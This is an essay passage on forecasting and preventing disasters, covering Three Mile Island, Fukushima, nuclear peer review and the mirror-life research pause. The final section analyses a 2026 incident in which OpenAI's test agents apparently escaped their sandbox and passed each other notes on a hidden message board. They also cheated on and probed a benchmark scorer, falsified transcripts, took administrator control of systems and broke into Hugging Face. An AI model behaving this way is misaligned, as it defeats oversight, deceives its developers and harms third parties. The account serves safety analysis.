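Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor was almost new, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. It shut down as designed, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling.

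About half the core melted at Three Mile Island. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, notes that months later people still assumed there had been no melt. WASH-1400 had been too pessimistic about what would follow a melt. It predicted that a molten core would eventually break through the containment building, but the fuel at Three Mile Island solidified inside the reactor vessel and very little radioactivity escaped.

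The Reactor Safety Study had correctly concluded that routine disturbances, small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk of an accident. Three Mile Island involved all three. Six months before it, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. The argument over the study's estimate of total risk had drawn attention away from its most useful part.

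The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a similar failure in September 1977. The same kind of valve stuck open as at Three Mile Island, and operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and was not harmed. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned 13 months before the accident that the same mistake could uncover the core at another plant. The engineer asked the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none.

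American reactors of these types had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a melt within that time was about 2%, which is some evidence that the rate was too low. However, many people at first did not count the accident as a melt. A paper in the journal Nuclear Technology, *WASH-1400* (1981), concluded from operating experience that the core-melt estimate could not be too low. The paper appeared more than a year before anyone put a camera into the damaged core.

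### The forecast against the record

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 20,551 reactor-years of operation in January 2026, with 415 reactors running. At 1 in 20,000, we would expect about one core melt in that time. How badly the forecast missed depends on what we count:

| What we count | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
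| Melted cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,100 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,900 | 9% |
| Accidents in light-water reactors, the family Rasmussen studied | 2 | 1 in 10,300 | 27% |

The 0.4% is misleading because it was calculated as if the three Fukushima melts were independent, although one tsunami caused them all. The 27% is slightly too high because it is based on the operating time of every kind of reactor. Broader definitions make the forecast look worse. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events that damaged a core, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. The World Nuclear Association lists a partial melt at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989 and about ten others, mostly in military or experimental reactors.

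The comparison has other limits. Rasmussen's team studied American plants of the 1970s and refused to project their figure to 2000 because they expected designs to improve. They did not consider the Soviet design used at Chernobyl. The Fukushima reactors, however, closely resembled the boiling-water reactor in the study and differed mainly in being on a coast exposed to tsunamis.

From the record, I think 1 in 20,000 was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of two to five. That error is much smaller than the one NASA's managers made. It also falls within the study's stated range, so the core melts alone cannot prove Lewis right that the range was far too narrow. Forecasts of costly accidents were further off. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds that accidents costing more than a billion dollars have happened about 100 times as often as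 safety analyses implied.

Nobody will be able to check the newest estimates in the same way. According to the World Nuclear Association, the best current plants have a calculated rate of about one core melt in a million reactor-years. If all 415 operating reactors were that safe, we would expect one melt every 2,400 years. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) therefore estimate the rate from near misses, which are much more common. Although one of them works at a Swiss nuclear plant, they regard the standard method as weakest at estimating the absolute level of overall risk.

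### Perrow, his critics and Sagan's test

Rasmussen's team and most of their critics agreed that a better analysis would miss fewer accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the Kemeny commission, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems no analysis could foresee every accident. He classified systems by their complexity and coupling. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another too quickly to allow recovery. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling error rarely causes serious damage. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that serious accidents there are "normal", meaning rare but unavoidable.

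Perrow argues that better management would not solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling need to be managed in opposite ways. Operators facing a baffling combination of faults need freedom to use their judgement, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions immediately. Adding safety devices also adds complexity, and one such device, the relief valve, was involved in the accident at Three Mile Island.

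Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley responded to Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations trained constantly, duplicated important checks and, in an emergency, gave authority to whoever knew most. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. This is good evidence that people can sometimes combine discipline with local judgement, which Perrow thought impossible. But the researchers had chosen organisations with good records, and while a carrier crew practises on thousands of real landings, no reactor crew gets that much practice at preventing meltdowns.

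The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This history was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the weapons had never caused an accidental war or an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found a long series of close calls in the archives. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

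In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the early-warning radar there so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack. If a bomb had gone off, the explosion might have looked like the attack that the flight was supposed to help rule out. Sagan also found that the military often kept such incidents quiet or explained them away, so it learned less from them than the Berkeley group's theory predicts.

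Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had never promised that there would be no accidents, and that Sagan had presented two partly compatible theories as rivals. The near misses show that unforeseen interactions happen even in organisations that take safety very seriously, but they do not show that a catastrophe is inevitable, since somebody caught each one in time. Perrow predicted that an accident would eventually happen but gave no rate, so his theory is compatible with any number of years without one.

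### TEPCO's tsunami calculation

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was simpler than the kind Perrow described. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the generators, switchboards and batteries. Three cores melted over the next few days, though it took about ten weeks to confirm this. The flood was the shared cause of the equipment failures, as in the example above. Lewis and colleagues had included tsunamis in a short list of such causes in 1978.

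TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, had also calculated the danger. In 2002 a Japanese government panel warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied this assumption to Fukushima and calculated a wave reaching 15.7 metres. The company had designed the plant's defences for 5.7 metres, and the oldest reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

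In June 2008 the engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, along with the option of building a seawall, which would take about four years. In July Muto decided to ask Japan's society of civil engineers to study whether the assumption was sound. TEPCO built no new defences in the meantime. It reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

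Asking for a second opinion was reasonable because experts disagreed about the 2002 warning, and a seawall started in 2008 might not have been finished in time. But watertight doors or a generator on higher ground would have been much quicker to install. Japanese courts have disagreed about how much weight the calculation deserved. A court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2025. In a civil case, a Tokyo court in 2022 ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen, but a higher court reversed the order in 2025.

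A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was "manmade" and had resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Both the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that rose above the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, but the regulator did not order the company to act. The commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulator, partly because the companies knew far more about their plants than the officials did.

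The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. That is hard to accept as the main cause, because Onagawa, another Japanese plant, was closer to the earthquake and met a tsunami of similar height but shut down safely. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea after Yanosuke Hirai, a senior engineer at the company, argued for the higher site. Insiders in the same country and industry had therefore recognised the danger and paid to avoid it.

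### Peer review by competitors

After Three Mile Island, American utilities realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could shut down all the others. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams drawn from its own staff and other utilities to inspect every plant about once every two years. INPO grades each plant and shows chief executives how they compare with their peers. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed much of INPO's influence to this peer pressure. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages plant staff to be frank but leaves the public unable to judge the inspections.

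Rees also described its limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the utility's directors, and its top managers soon left. The inspectors had recognised the problem long before, but the owners did not act until a regulator used its power to close the plant.

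American plants did become more reliable. In 1980 the typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. INPO's contribution is difficult to measure because every utility joined, leaving no comparison group. The NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms in the same period. Some plants were also sold to companies that competed in electricity markets, and the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at those plants did not get worse and may have improved. Fewer shutdowns also save money, so utilities had a reason to prevent them even without INPO.

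Peer review can still miss a serious defect. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world had set up a body similar to INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), and TEPCO was a member. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) cites WANO's chairman as saying that the industry was overconfident in assessing risk and often underreported the severity of accidents.

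## Mirror life: researchers who called for their own work to stop

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in Science, warned that mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants around the world. Several of the paper's 38 authors had once hoped to create such organisms, but they had not built one when they decided that nobody should. TEPCO, by contrast, already had reactors at Fukushima and electricity to sell when its engineers calculated that a 15.7-metre wave could reach the site.

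Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids (apart from one that is symmetrical) and their DNA from right-handed nucleotides. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would have the opposite handedness. Evolution cannot produce one, because it works in small steps and a cell with only a few reversed molecules would sicken or die. None exists today, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

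### Why a mirror bacterium might spread

Biological molecules bind to one another largely by shape, and a reversed molecule often fits its usual partner as badly as a left hand fits a right-hand glove. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. Immune cells detect them with receptors that are also handed, then cut up their proteins and use the pieces to start a wider response. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues inferred that mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked inside a host. They also might not need to adapt to each host, so one strain could infect many species.

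Outside the body, viruses and other microbes normally keep bacteria in check. The viruses could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes might be unable to digest it. It could then spread like an invasive species with few predators, and people, crops and wildlife would be repeatedly exposed to it. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat the world's soils and forests. John Glass, one of the authors, told Scientific American that none of them had thought of a countermeasure that could save the biosphere (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

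All of this is inference, and the authors said only that they could not rule out the worst case. McCarty and Moorhouse point out in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the roughly 300-page technical report that accompanied the article.

### How the goal became a worry

The basic warning was 32 years old by then. In 1992, after a team had made a mirror-image protein, the Purdue University chemists James Brewster and Michael Laskowski wrote that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack by normal life. They advised anyone planning to make it to think the matter through first and to expect trouble from their peers, but few people followed up on the warning.

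In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," Glass recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). The foundation then funded a group to work towards mirror cells. The grant was $3 million according to McCarty and Moorhouse, or $4 million according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. Chinese and German government funders also supported mirror biology.

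Glass said that the 2019 meeting had included no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease. Chemists did not know how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, and biologists did not know how large a mirror molecule chemists could make. This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, except that the information failed to pass between disciplines, and no manager was responsible for combining it.

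People outside the programme pushed to examine the danger. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and a staff member suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt had helped invent the gene drive, a way of spreading a genetic change through a wild population, and had then argued for strict limits on its use. In February 2022 he took his concerns about mirror life to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something.

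Relman could not reassure him, and asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find the flaw. None did, and he told Ornes that "something about it was new to every person". Relman and Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origin of life, then gathered a group to try to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Szostak and Glass became its co-chairs, according to Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025).

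Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared the 2019 grant. She came to think the risk was real, and said she was embarrassed not to have raised it herself. Glass's first reaction in early 2024 was that the risk could not be real. As Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy went through the arguments with him, he began to feel ill at the thought of where 20 years of his work might lead.

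Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was also unworried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier stages, in which immune cells have to detect an invader before antibody production can begin. An immunologist at the 2019 meeting might therefore have falsely reassured the biologists if asked only for a first impression.

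Open Philanthropy follows the ideas of effective altruism, as the FTX Future Fund did. In biology, somebody had the job of looking for dangers, and Open Philanthropy raised a question that the specialists had neglected for decades. If the danger is real, this is some evidence against Cowen's doubts about the movement's judgement.

Most of the 38 authors say they were sceptical at first. This is reassuring about their motives, but the group was not a random sample of biologists, since anyone who stayed unconvinced had no reason to sign. They had also discussed the arguments with one another for months, so their signatures are not 38 independent judgements.

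### What the authors asked for

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted institutions to forbid research with that aim and funders not to pay for it. They also proposed stopping work on a few components that would bring a mirror cell within reach, such as a complete mirror genome, and considering ways to monitor sales of certain materials. Under this rule, anyone who wants to proceed has to show that it is safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

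The authors wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs and research, and they thought most work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness should continue. They also suggested studying how mirror molecules affect the immune system and how to detect mirror bacteria, without making any. In November 2026, Nield (2026) reported a possible detection method in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

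The researchers could recommend a complete stop partly because they saw little to lose. Mirror bacteria might one day manufacture useful mirror molecules, but chemists can make those in other ways. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 1-in-10,000 chance that creating mirror bacteria would eventually kill everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which a somewhat cheaper way of making drugs could not justify. Someone who thinks the researchers are much too alarmed can therefore still agree with their main recommendation.

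### Funders and governments respond

Relman and others briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments before publication, and a series of meetings followed. In 2025 scientists marked the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where geneticists had drawn up rules for combining DNA from different organisms. According to a report cited in slides from a later workshop at the National Academies in Washington, nobody at the anniversary meeting argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. In June the Institut Pasteur hosted a conference in Paris, and the chair of its ethics committee said afterwards that research to create mirror life should not be pursued. Participants at a meeting organised by two American universities left aside whether such work should ever happen. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes their discussion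 of how governance and public dialogue could develop along with the science.

These meetings were less independent than they look. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up by scientists behind the warning, helped to pay for the universities' meeting. It also requested and financed the National Academies workshop, according to the front matter of the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The fund's director, James Smith, is one of the 38 authors, and Coefficient Giving is among its backers. The director who chose the reviewers at Brookhaven wanted to start the collider, whereas this fund wanted mirror life stopped.

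RAND, an American research institute, funded its policy guide with its own money. It also published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which urges the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it. But Matthew Nicotra, another of the 38, worked on both papers. A better check may come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has asked forecasters about the likely routes to mirror life and the effects of regulation.

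UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy prohibiting federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Institutions that violate the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

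The policy does not ban privately funded work, though institutions that take federal money have to report it. A wider ban would need legislation. In September, the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that no government had yet banned mirror-life research by law.

### Scientists who disagree

Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks mirror bacteria would compete badly and are unlikely to appear soon. He told Ornes that they were "about position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity, though he wants the research and discussion to continue. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would have trouble using many common nutrients, but answer that having few predators might make up for this and that nature contains enough food without handedness. Neither side can say how these effects would balance in a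 real ecosystem.

Other critics cite glycans, carbohydrates that occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in some disease-causing microbes. The immune system recognises both forms, so reversed handedness does not always prevent detection. But an immune system that detected a few mirror molecules might still respond too weakly to stop an infection.

The sharpest practical dispute is over mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. Adamala would forbid them because she thinks they would remove one of the last big obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, replies that they could produce useful medicines more efficiently, and that a living mirror organism remains far beyond current science. The risks of building mirror bacteria clearly outweigh the benefits, but I find mirror ribosomes a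 much harder question because they have more plausible benefits and cannot spread by themselves.

Experiments on isolated mirror molecules could reduce the uncertainty, as the measurements at Oak Ridge did for the fear of igniting the atmosphere, but they cannot test the whole forecast. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, the absence of a disaster will not show whether such a bacterium would have been lethal, harmless or impossible to make. The researchers' restraint therefore cannot prove that they were right, though they may deserve credit for how they handled the question.

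### What made stopping cheap

Adamala and colleagues stressed that the danger was probably at least a decade away, which left time to prevent it. No laboratory had a mirror cell and no company had a product to withdraw. But the long timescale had also made the danger easier to ignore. Relman said that 20 years ago the argument was almost entirely theoretical, and synthetic biologists did not seriously consider it. The warning succeeded when the technology was advanced enough to seem real but nobody yet depended on it.

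Little money was at stake either. A grant of $3 million or $4 million matters to a few laboratories, but it is far less than the cost of delaying a shuttle programme or closing a nuclear plant. The researchers also exempted mirror-molecule drugs, which have the clearest commercial value. The dispute over ribosomes fits this explanation, since Zhu works on the mirror molecules that stricter limits might affect. But he also knows the chemistry unusually well, so his interest in the outcome is no reason to dismiss his argument.

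It is less clear that the researchers had little status at stake. University of Utah biochemist Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life, and Glass had spent two decades working on the synthetic cells that might make it possible. If Hutmacher and colleagues are right about identity, Glass should have been especially hard to persuade. He may have been easier to persuade because he could keep making synthetic cells of ordinary handedness, and because scientists can also take pride in warning the world.

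Having other research to turn to probably helped many of the authors in the same way. An engineer who works on only one product doesn't have that option. The evidence that it helped the authors is indirect and comes mostly from how much of their fields they left open.

The participants' own accounts most strongly support bringing in outsiders. The field's leaders had not heard of Esvelt's worry or, in most cases, the relevant immunology. They changed their minds after people from other disciplines questioned them at length. Of the four steps from hazard to action, they needed the most help with seeing the hazard. Once they had accepted it, they gave up fairly little by acting.

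Glass told Noema, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that he could imagine a future drug company promising to build "mirror life that is completely safe" and asking the public to trust its containment. By then the company would have investors and a product in development, and its scientists would have much more to lose than a grant if they stopped.

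## OpenAI and the July 2026 break-in by its own AI agents

Glass's imagined drug company would ask the public to trust its containment. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had its own containment fail in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing escaped from an isolated computer system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for developers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reacting to the results. These agents had been on the internet for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI's staff to discover what they were doing. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its customers' data, but one of the main fears about AI is that systems will escape their developers' control.

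### What OpenAI expected of the test

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Companies run such tests to learn what safeguards a model will need before release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with hacking. A research model carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

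With the filters off, safety depended on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no direct connection to the internet or, in most cases, to other agents. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this a "highly isolated environment". The one deliberate gap was an internal service that fetched software from the internet for agents to install. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, explains that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in this service.

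In many training runs, OpenAI also used automated monitors to read the reasoning that its models write out before they act, but it did not use them in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. July's monitors might have done less well, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring techniques with the benefit of hindsight. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The models were therefore most dangerous in these tests, where OpenAI relied most heavily on a single barrier.

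### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes signs of trouble from early May:

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8–13 May | One tried to reach the internet during training and failed; others began leaving notes for one another in the software service | No response that OpenAI has described |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access |
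| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the takeover, closed the known routes and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and shared login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed | No response that OpenAI has described |
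| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, ran programs on dozens of its servers and copied private code and data | No response that OpenAI has described |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced an intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Investigated an alert, made the connection to Hugging Face on the 20th and announced it on the 21st |

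Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, KQED reported. On 17 July, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim of the attack, which its own agents had carried out. OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected the attack to the tests after they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins.

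Failing to act on the agents' behaviour in May may also have made the July model more likely to break out. The research model was still in training while agents had the message board and internet access, and training rewards a model for completing tasks, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common over one of these training runs, and that some had earned rewards. The shuttle case was different in this respect, because ignoring damage to the O-rings did not make the next ring weaker.

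### What the agents were after

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of METR's report. According to METR's figures, as reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

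OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, and OpenAI's August account supports this. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. Some had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so hundreds of agents had attacked another company with no possible benefit to their scores.

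Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to join in. Some agents read the messages, called the activity unethical and refused to take part, so even copies of the same model behaved differently.

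METR's investigation had limits. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, after most of the early signs. The investigators could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the records, even though one of those models had taken part in the attack. METR also found that agents had falsified 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says the attempts it observed targeted automated scorers and did not alter the logs that its own monitors read. METR's work is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but most public information about OpenAI's staff in May and June comes from OpenAI.

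### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all work on the research model five days later. It also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. By 26 August some research had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened. It now requires monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests.

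OpenAI also admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued even after responders had confirmed that agents were misusing the service. If the new rule had been in force and the alert had counted as severe, the test would have stopped two weeks before the break-in.

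### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, that it ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and that its culture put growth ahead of safety. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices it objects to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It is also seeking penalties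 of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general's office, although the state accuses it of obstructing the investigation. The comparison with other companies has some support. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, a rival developer, had disclosed similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. These incidents make OpenAI look less unusual, but they also made the attack easier to foresee.

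In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Each was visible beforehand. No OpenAI model had ever solved the 198 tasks, the company had trained the research model to be persistent, and responders had seen the message board in June. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate, or that they would attack Hugging Face in particular.

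By 7 July, though, another escape was clearly foreseeable, because agents had already defeated the same service in two different ways in little more than a month. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet the next day. California's criticism of that restart can be fair even if no one could have predicted the exact flaw or target.

An earlier suit by a public interest law group went further, claiming that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's account supports only a weaker claim, that some employees knew about smaller breaches and the leaders handling the July outage did not understand what those breaches meant.

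### Four mechanisms of drift

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies show the same four mechanisms that preceded Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They think a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens within those procedures. They mention the Hugging Face incident only briefly, as evidence that models can escape containment, and do not examine how OpenAI handled it. The public record allows a rough test of each mechanism.

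**Production pressure.** Barkett and colleagues argue that competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to slow down have to prove their case. This could explain the decision not to stop the test in June and the restart two days after staff found the takeover. But OpenAI has not published its reasons for either decision, and no public document shows that a deadline influenced them. The on-call staff may instead have thought that hacking was normal during a hacking test. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that operators act in good faith on the information they have, and nothing in OpenAI's account of the June decision contradicts that assumption.

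**False assurance from past success.** According to Barkett and colleagues, each test passed and each release without a disaster makes the next one seem safer to AI companies. OpenAI had validated its sandbox, and its staff had not recognised any outside harm from the earlier breaches. But agents had got past the sandbox in May, and the people who restarted the tests knew about the takeover in June. They seem to have relied more on a repair than on past success.

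Cheating is a better example. AI researchers have known for a decade that models find unintended ways to earn rewards, and OpenAI calls this a common problem that it constantly works to reduce. Most of the cheating it sees is minor, such as looking up an answer on a public website. Some shortcuts are desirable, so it is hard to separate acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. A developer used to finding and patching this behaviour could easily treat a more serious case as another familiar nuisance. This would be close to what Vaughan meant by normalisation, though there is no direct evidence that OpenAI's staff reasoned this way.

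**Structural secrecy** fits this case best. One team saw forbidden internet access in May, and responders recognised the message board in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know that the board existed or how significant it was. They cleared it by accident when they rebuilt the service. This could happen without anyone hiding anything. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, because it is less damaging than saying that leaders knew and carried on. But OpenAI also had to admit that its staff had held the relevant information for weeks, which it had little reason to invent.

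**Weakened oversight.** Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies to Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI companies likewise design, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. OpenAI's own staff decided whether the test should continue, and outsiders examined the agents' behaviour only afterwards, on terms that OpenAI had agreed to. There is no sign that OpenAI's internal tests had ever been under strong outside oversight, so "erosion" is the wrong word for this case. A review of products before release would probably have missed the danger, since OpenAI never planned to release the main model.

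The incident is therefore good evidence for one of the four mechanisms and partial evidence for the others. It also happened much faster than the usual cases. NASA flew with damaged O-rings for more than four years, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company two months after leaving their first note. That left less time for people to get used to the warning signs, but also less time for information to reach the right people.

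### What cases of disaster cannot show

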